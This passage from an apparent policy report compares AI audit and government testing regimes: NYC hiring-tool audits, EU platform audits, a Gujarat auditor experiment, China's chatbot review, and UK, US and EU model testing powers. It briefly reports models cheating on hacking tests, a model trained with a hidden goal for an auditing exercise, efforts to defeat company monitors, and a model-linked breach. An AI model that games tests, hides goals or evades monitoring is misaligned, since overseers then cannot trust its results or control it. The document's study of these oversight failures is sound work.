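In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would affect audits mainly through what it lets states do. The original bill's ban on new state duties could have stopped other states from copying Illinois and might have led to a legal fight over SB 315, whose audits had not begun. Lori Trahan's November revision would avoid this by keeping stricter state laws. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

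No Australian law requires AI developers to hire auditors, and the country's existing AI standards are voluntary. The government's November plan would create a regulator for frontier AI companies. Australia would need binding standards before requiring audits, because until then auditors could only check a company against promises it is free to drop.

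## Have compulsory audits worked, and does it matter who pays the auditor?

Illinois's first audits of frontier developers are more than a year away, so evidence on compulsory audits must come from elsewhere. New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. In India, researchers tested the effect of no longer letting factories choose and pay their pollution auditors.

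### How New York City measures bias

Under the city's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year. It must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

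If the tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is:

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. A ratio of 0.60 would normally call for a closer look, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The city's guidance says employers don't have to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool.

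Publishing a bad ratio from an honest audit is risky because it may help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to say expressly that a hiring practice can be illegal because of its effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024).

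The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools weren't covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two employers buy the same program. One treats its score as the most important factor, while the other gives the score and the interview equal weight. Only the first needs an audit, and applicants have no way to tell how either employer weighs the score.

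Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. It also makes the published results hard to interpret, because an employer that expects a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered. The published audits may therefore come mainly from employers that expected good ratios. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8.

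Illinois's test is better in this respect because it depends on computation and revenue, so a developer can't escape its audit by saying that managers mostly ignore the model. But the developer still decides what to promise in its own framework.

### What the published audits left out

By November 2024, a second group of researchers, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, had found 116 audits in 44 reports by at least 11 auditors. Their paper, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), reports that 53% of these audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the earlier finding, because a single audit contains many ratios, and most of them can be 0.8 or higher even if one is lower.

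The larger problem was missing data. Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits left out some people for this reason. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of exactly 0.8, but another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the result would be:

Women's selection rate = 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27

Impact ratio = 0.27 ÷ 0.50 = 0.53

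If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. The published figure of 0.8 could therefore hide a serious disparity against women or a disparity against men. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in figures that employers present as audit results.

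Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the city's method compares the share of each group that scores above the median, although an employer may interview only the top scorers. An auditor who follows the method exactly could therefore miss a large disparity in who gets interviewed. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews the top 100 scorers and 80 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

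The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit on one employer's website may contain little or no data about that employer. Auditors can use test data if there aren't enough real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, which can't reveal much about how a tool treats people. Another auditor marked tools as "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

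### When the state checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department identified one problem when it looked at 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations.

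According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department chose those companies from Cornell University's and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits. So even the stricter count leaves out employers that used a tool and posted nothing.

Complaints were supposed to fill this gap, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Even a perfect helpline would have missed many violations, because applicants don't know to complain when an employer fails to tell them about the tool.

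Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the department has this power and rarely used it. The department blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement.

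Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't say whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. For an employer with 1,000 applicants, the maximum could be anywhere from $1,500 to $1.5 million a day. This ambiguity matters little while the department looks for so few violations.

Local Law 144 made public some figures that nobody had before, and it created a small auditing industry. It is much harder to show that the law reduced discrimination, because researchers don't know which employers use these tools and so can't compare those that had an audit with those that should have had one but didn't.

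### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of every online platform or search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning that it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission publishes the list of designated services, so anyone can see which ones must be audited.

Under the DSA, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined reports from the first round, in which EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists other services that EY audited, including Google Search and Pinterest. EY was already auditing the annual accounts of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which the DSA allows. The DSA bans auditors from selling related non-audit services to the platform for a year before and after the audit,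 and limits them to ten consecutive years. But an auditor who upsets a client could still risk losing a separate contract, such as the one to audit its accounts.

The DSA requires the auditor to give "a reasonable level of assurance" about all the platform's duties under the law, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). Each report must end with an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", terms that *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes from the law. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

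Under the Commission's detailed rules, one negative conclusion on a single duty makes the overall audit opinion negative. A platform that mislabels some advertisements could get the same overall grade as one that ignores half the law, so readers need the conclusions on each duty. Those conclusions also vary in quality, because an auditor can easily check whether a platform has a complaints form but has no agreed way to measure whether its recommendations harm public debate. Audits of frontier developers will have the same measurement problem.

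Platforms must publish their reports but may remove confidential information. The Commission gets the full version, which is better than officials receiving only the redacted one.

The Commission also has its own investigators. It opened a case against X in December 2023, before any audit report existed, and in December 2025 fined the company €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers. An auditor's favourable opinion is less dangerous when the regulator can also investigate, a check that New York City largely lacked.

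### The Gujarat experiment

New York City and the EU both let companies choose their auditors, so neither provides evidence of what happens when companies don't choose. The best direct evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must have a yearly environmental audit.

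The existing system had many of the protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports. No audit firm could examine the same factory for more than three years in a row. But each factory hired and paid its own auditor, and the going price for an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements.

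The study covered 473 factories. Researchers randomly placed about half under a reformed system, which changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

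The engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare both groups with an independent measurement.

| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
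| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seem to have invented figures that met the limit but were not low enough to raise suspicion.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned them than where the factory had hired them. This makes it unlikely that the reform worked just by attracting more honest auditors.

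Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) These factories had good reason to respond, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. More truthful audits would probably achieve less in New York City, where a bad result requires no action.

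The Gujarat experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed or prove that central payment works by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still skip the work if nobody repeats the readings. Repeat visits are less effective if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency remains valuable.

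### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest applies most directly to AI, because a frontier developer that hires its own auditor can choose one with easy tests, just as a factory could. The Gujarat results also suggest that a register of qualified auditors won't be enough, because 29% of the readings there were false even though auditors had to be certified and could be removed.

Repeat checks would also suit AI. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on a saved copy of the same model, with the same settings and tools. This would catch invented results and careless work, but not poor tests that were run honestly, since the second team would get the same uninformative results.

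That limits how far governments can copy the bonus for accuracy. The engineers in Gujarat could measure dust in a chimney and treat the result as correct. AI auditors have no equivalent measurement for the most serious risks, so a regulator couldn't easily tell which of two conflicting audits deserved the bonus.

Alternatively, a regulator could test auditors on a fault it already knows about, by having a developer train a hidden fault into a copy of a model and asking the auditors to examine it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar exercise for research. Three of four teams found the hidden goal that had been trained into a model, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Such exercises would show which auditors are good at finding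 planted faults, although natural ones may be harder to find.

Random assignment is harder when there are few auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the study area, all doing roughly the same job. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and they specialise in different risks, so a lottery among all of them could assign a biosecurity team to examine cyberattacks. The state could instead draw lots among the teams qualified in each subject, or choose the team itself.

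AI audits also involve more confidential information than measurements of chimney emissions do. Switching auditors every year would expose a developer's most sensitive information to more people, and each new team would need time to learn how the company works. Assigning each auditor for three years might be a reasonable compromise.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

In financial auditing, companies still hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the auditors of US public companies. The PCAOB decides who may do these audits, reviews a selection of their work and can impose fines. Most of its budget comes from fees on public companies and brokers.

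PCAOB inspectors still find serious faults. In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. A deficient audit doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB also often picks riskier audits to inspect, so the rate for all audits may be lower.

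These figures are striking for a profession with detailed standards, formal qualifications and a century of practice, none of which AI auditing has. The figures exist only because somebody inspects the auditors and publishes the results, and nobody could calculate an equivalent rate for AI audits today.

The inspections can't show how much of the trouble comes from clients paying their auditors, since auditors also make ordinary mistakes. Evidence from credit ratings points more clearly to payment as a cause. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

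### Money isn't the only thing auditors want

Independent AI evaluators face the same problem as credit-rating agencies, and they also depend on the companies they evaluate for continued access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor-registration law, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

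An evaluator can refuse payment and still depend on the company for access. METR took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation, for example, but it had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. A legal right of access would have changed that, but paying METR from a public fund would not have.

Rules on conflicts of interest tend not to cover this dependence. An early version of Bauer-Kahan's bill banned auditors from having a financial interest in the company "other than financial compensation for performing an audit", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The exception is unavoidable if companies pay their auditors, but the audit fee is the financial interest most likely to matter. That version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, which would have given them less reason to be lenient with a possible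 future employer.

Companies gain further influence when they can restrict what is published. Anthropic says it will redact only security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, and will not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, the law professor who warned of "cultural capture", told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A regulator with the full report could settle disputes over what to remove.

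More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking companies to use evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Using several groups may protect independence as much as any rule about payment. If one evaluator softens its findings, another may not, and a company that drops its harshest critic will find it harder to claim it had no choice.

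### Are there enough auditors?

Assigning several audit teams to each company would take many more people than the field has. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines add privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias, physical safety and the company's internal incentives to the list of subjects.

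Anthropic has given six METR employees desks and wide access. Placing two independent teams of that size at each of five developers, with the same access, would take 60 people, most of whom could work for the developers instead. That is a small number for an industry this rich, but the auditors can't all come from the companies they will examine.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, cited the shortage in opposing California's bill, saying AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. But at least 11 auditors appeared in New York City soon after the law created a market there. The quality of their work suggests that a government should introduce inspections at the same time as it creates the market.

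Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies that have an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. New York City's audits support his point, but a voluntary system reaches only companies that want to be examined.

### Who should choose and pay?

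Governments have more options than leaving everything to the company or doing everything themselves. The table lists who chooses the auditor separately from who pays, because these can be different parties.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires an auditor | Company | Company | Local Law 144 and the DSA | Auditor wants to be rehired |
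| Company hires an auditor whom a public body inspects | Company | Company; fees fund the inspectors | Audits of US public companies | Inspectors find faults after the opinion is out |
| Regulator chooses, company pays | Regulator | Company | UK Online Safety Act | Regulator must know whom to choose |
| Assignment with pooled payment | Regulator or a lottery | Common fund | Gujarat experiment | Few qualified auditors to assign |
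| State employs the auditors | State | Taxes or a levy | State audit offices | Pay and political pressure |

Leaving both decisions to the company is the weakest arrangement, and Illinois will start with it. State inspections would improve it at modest cost. Officials could repeat some tests, check the auditor's notes and publish how often they found faults.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. She compares today's arrangement to the bond market before 2008, when sellers could in effect shop for a rating. Anthropic has also endorsed a pool. A pool would break the link between a particular finding and a particular fee, provided the companies had no say in how the money was spent.

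A levy could fill the pool. The DSA charges large platforms a fee to pay for the Commission's supervision, capped at 0.05% of worldwide annual net income, but a similar charge on AI developers would collect nothing from one that was losing money, however powerful its models. A charge of 0.05% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a developer with revenue of $20 billion, more than the several million dollars that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a high-assurance audit. From a developer at Illinois's threshold of $500 million, it would raise only $250,000, less than their estimate for the most basic level. Large developers would therefore have to subsidise audits of smaller ones, which they might resist. Meta and TikTok have won a court case over how the Commission set its fee.

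A simpler reform is to let the regulator choose the auditor and make the company pay. The UK's Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, appoint a "skilled person" to report on an online service at the service's expense. The report can help Ofcom investigate a possible violation or understand the risks of the service's systems. This approach needs no new fund, and the auditor doesn't have to please the company to win the next job. The auditor still has a reason to please Ofcom, which could be a problem if Ofcom wanted a particular answer.

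Auditors employed by the state depend least on the company's goodwill, and they could build up knowledge across several developers. But governments pay less than AI companies, and a government that wants its own industry to win may not welcome a critical report. Public staff can also do a superficial job, as New York City's department did. A different public body discovered this by checking the same 32 cases, which is another argument for having a second check.

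The regulator should choose the auditor, the company should pay a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result, and a second team should repeat part of the audit. The law must also guarantee the auditor access, because otherwise the company can still influence the audit no matter who pays. This arrangement would use most of what was tried in Gujarat without waiting for a levy.

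## When do governments test models themselves?

Governments can also test a model with their own staff instead of relying on an auditor. China reviews public chatbots before launch. The UK and the US test models that companies agree to hand over. The EU can demand access by law but, as far as is publicly known, has not yet used that power.

### What a state laboratory adds, and what it costs

The best reason for a government to test models itself is that it may know things an auditor doesn't. A private biosecurity team can test whether a model explains the published steps for growing a dangerous virus, but a government team may know from intelligence which unpublished step has held up a real weapons programme, and can test whether the model helps with it. US Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in November that outside testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government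 reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

But a testing agency doesn't get this knowledge automatically. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that US agencies would first have to give the testers clearances and agree on how to share classified data. No usable arrangements for this exist yet.

Government testers also have no commercial client, so a company can't replace them with someone more lenient. A legislature can give them rights that METR could never get by contract, such as access that a company can't withdraw or the power to keep a model off the market, but few legislatures have done so.

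Finding skilled staff is the main difficulty for government evaluators. Khan says they have to hire people who have worked at leading AI companies, because the expertise barely exists elsewhere. Computing power is a smaller problem, since testing a finished model takes much less of it than training one.

AI agents have made testing slower. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether the booking was correct, but an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct booking, so testers have to examine every step.

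Testing also delays releases. If a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, a month of testing prevents hospitals and banks from using it to repair their own systems during that time. The delay may be worth accepting, since attackers can't use the model either.

### China: a review before launch

China's review covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot. A provider goes through these steps:

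1. It files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), explaining what the algorithm does and how it works.
2. It carries out a security assessment, or hires a contractor to do so, and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office along with its test questions and banned keywords.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves through a test account. The national office then decides whether to add the service to a public register.

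The process often takes several months. An app that runs on an already registered model needs only a simpler local registration. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and just over 600 by November 2025. By then, about 300 more apps had completed local registration.

The current national standard for the security assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets these tests:

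| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 random items | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks the training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model answers questions about all the listed risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Model gets questions it should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
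| Model gets questions it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a model that avoids politics altogether could fail.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others concern business violations, people's rights (such as privacy) and accuracy in specialised fields. A provider must write at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the rest.

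None of the 31 risks deals specifically with biological weapons, hacking by AI agents or a model escaping its developer's control. The pass marks would also be too lenient for those dangers, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for biased remarks but would be reckless for instructions on making nerve gas. The provider also writes the question bank, so it can train the model to answer those questions well.

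China's generative AI measures don't cover models that a company never offers to the public, so a Chinese company could have run the test that led to the Hugging Face breach without this review.

Registration is therefore decent evidence that a chatbot avoids banned political content, but it provides little information about the catastrophic risks that concern British and American testers. China's experience does show that a state can review hundreds of services if it standardises the tests and leaves most of the work to the providers.

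### Testing by agreement in the UK and the US

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on companies' promises to give it access to their models. Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic agreed to let it test their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. In 2024, Computer Weekly relayed reports that some developers had not allowed this testing. In response, a parliamentary committee proposed that the government publicly name companies that refused (UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*).

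The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. In July 2026, it published a comparison of the hacking abilities of leading open and closed models. The Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Knowing the gap helps a government estimate how long it has to prepare before anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability.

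The institute also tried to defeat the systems AI companies use to monitor their own models. It found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A model that cheats may score high without having the skill being tested, so testers who rely on the score could overestimate its hacking ability and miss what the cheating shows about how it behaves.

In the US, the testing agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then the agency had completed more than 40 assessments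 (SecureWorld, *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, 2026).

The agency has stopped publishing its findings, so it is hard to tell what it has tested since. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped, the Associated Press reports. The agency gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the agency still has no permanent leader.

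The White House has meanwhile taken closer control of CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. The move could give the agency more influence and perhaps more money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether that is happening.

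President Trump's June order created a second voluntary route, in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this does not authorise compulsory licensing. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the participating companies know the framework's details. Other developers therefore can't prepare for the tests, and the public doesn't know what would make a model fail.

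A company that refuses access to either agency breaks no AI law, but in the US refusal may still be risky. The Next Web suggests that companies signed the testing agreements partly to show cooperation before the government could make it compulsory. The government can also restrict a model through export controls. According to CSIS, it issued a directive on 12 June that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

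British ministers have less of this leverage because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AISI believed AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this was not certain (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). In response, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*), but they can decline.

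### The EU can demand access

Unlike the British and American agencies, the Commission has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It can do so to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough to tell. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

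The Commission can test models through its AI Office or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. A developer that refuses faces the same maximum fine as one that ignores an information request.

Since its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission has sent information requests but announced no Article 92 evaluation. Requesting documents first makes sense for compliance checks, since documents take less work to examine than models and may answer the question. It is less useful if officials suspect a dangerous ability that the developer has never tested for, because no document will describe it. The Act lets the Commission go straight to testing in such a case.

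The Commission may find it hard to use this power on the models behind this year's incidents. A developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an internal research model. The main model from the Hugging Face attack has also been shut down and encrypted, so even if the Commission won that argument, it could test the model only if OpenAI could restore it in working order.

### Who can act on a bad result?

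A test protects the public only if someone can act on the results, and in most places that is still the developer. On 30 November, for example, Anthropic said it would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety. The table compares government powers as of 4 December 2026.

| Place | Who could act | What they could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | CAC | Refuse registration or suspend a public service | Binding |
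| EU | Commission | Require a developer to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Binding since August 2026 |
| California | State officials, subject to judicial review | Order an emergency shutdown if a developer won't contain its system | Recommended in November |
| US, AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Department of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Proposed |
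| UK | A new regulator | Pause risky training and tests, delay or ban a release, suspend a service | Recommended in November |

The EU's power to recall a model works gradually. The Commission can require safety fixes if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model where necessary and appropriate. Before making a request, the Commission may discuss the problem with the developer, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, it can make them binding and close the matter. A developer that ignores a request can be fined, but could challenge the fine in court. This process is better suited to a model with weak safeguards than to an emergency such as an agent attacking hospitals.

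California's proposed shutdown order is meant for that kind of emergency. CalMatters reports that the state would also require large developers to show in advance that they can turn their systems off. In June, a CSIS comparison of frontier AI bills found that none of the newer state bills contained the shutdown requirement that had been so controversial in SB 1047, but the incidents of the summer and autumn revived the idea.

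How well judicial review protects both sides will depend on its timing. If officials needed a judge's approval first, an attack could continue while lawyers argued. If review came only afterwards, a mistaken order could cut off thousands of customers, possibly including emergency services. Legislators could let officials act at once but make the order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it.

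The federal AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have applied to that breach, which began in a test.

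These powers would have little effect on a model whose weights are already public. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing the weights but can't delete existing copies, so a decision about an open-weight model has to come before release to be useful.

### The UK committee's separate regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's protections. One is that no law entitles the government to access a model, and another is that nobody has the power to halt an unsafe release. Developers told the committee they wouldn't release unsafe models. But they use different safety limits, and each company judges whether its own model meets them.

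The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under the bill, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change to a system would trigger a new assessment.

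The committee could have given the enforcement powers to AISI, which already has the experts. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues against this because it would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. Companies might be less open with a tester that could fine them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, however, warned in July that AISI's work was disconnected from enforcement and called for a regulator that could compel access (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)).

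The committee's plan addresses both concerns, but AISI and the regulator would compete for the same few specialists. If the regulator hired none, it would struggle to judge AISI's advice. Companies would also quickly work out that anything they told AISI could reach the regulator, so keeping the two bodies separate may protect companies' trust in AISI less than supporters hope.

The UK has little control over AI development abroad. A British regulator could stop a company from selling a model in the UK, but it couldn't easily pause a training run in California. The threat of losing British customers might persuade a developer to allow testing, but probably not to abandon its next model.

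### Would compulsory federal testing be more than advice?

In June OpenAI proposed that Congress require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan's main criticism is that such a requirement binds only as far as the agency has the capacity to carry it out. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and a team needs 30 days to test one. That is 900 days of work, so three teams could manage if releases came at regular intervals:

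30 models × 30 days = 900 days

900 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5 teams

But if all five developers submitted a model on the same day, three teams could finish only three tests within 30 days. The other two models would go on sale untested, even though the agency had enough staff for an average month. A developer that feared a bad result could also choose a busy month to submit its model.

The agency's record gives some grounds for optimism. It had done 40 assessments by May 2026, about two a month since the first agreements. However, that figure doesn't show how thorough the assessments were, and a compulsory evaluation that could end up in court would probably need more work. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, ten times what the agency gets now. Khan expects the difficulty to be hiring experts and setting up classified computing systems, which more money can't fix immediately.

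Gottheimer's American AI Security Act handles the deadline slightly better. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days for a review and allow a 30-day extension. In the example above, the three teams could test the remaining two models in the second month. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. But this bill also lets them release it if the government runs out of time.

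Some deadline is necessary, because without one an understaffed agency could hold up a safe model for months, or a government could punish a company by never finishing its test. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Congress could also let the developer sell to a small group of vetted customers in the meantime, which would make the delay less harmful.

OpenAI's plan has another weakness, which more staff would not fix. Even if CAISI finished on time and found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could still release it. The developer would face bad publicity and possibly lawsuits, but Khan notes that liability can't undo a catastrophe. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

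Congress has moved towards Anthropic's position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three frontier AI proposals that would give the government power to block dangerous models: the MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. MONITOR goes furthest and would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Testing capacity would matter even more under such a licensing system, because a shortage of testers would keep models off the market. Under OpenAI's plan, the same shortage would let models be released unchecked. Licensing would therefore give developers a strong reason to lobby for a bigger testing budget.

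## How can regulators see enough without exposing personal data and trade secrets?

Government testers, auditors and officials who read incident reports need information that could cause harm if it leaked. Some of it is about people who used an AI system or were affected by it. Some would help the company's competitors, and some would help an attacker.

### One incident, three interests

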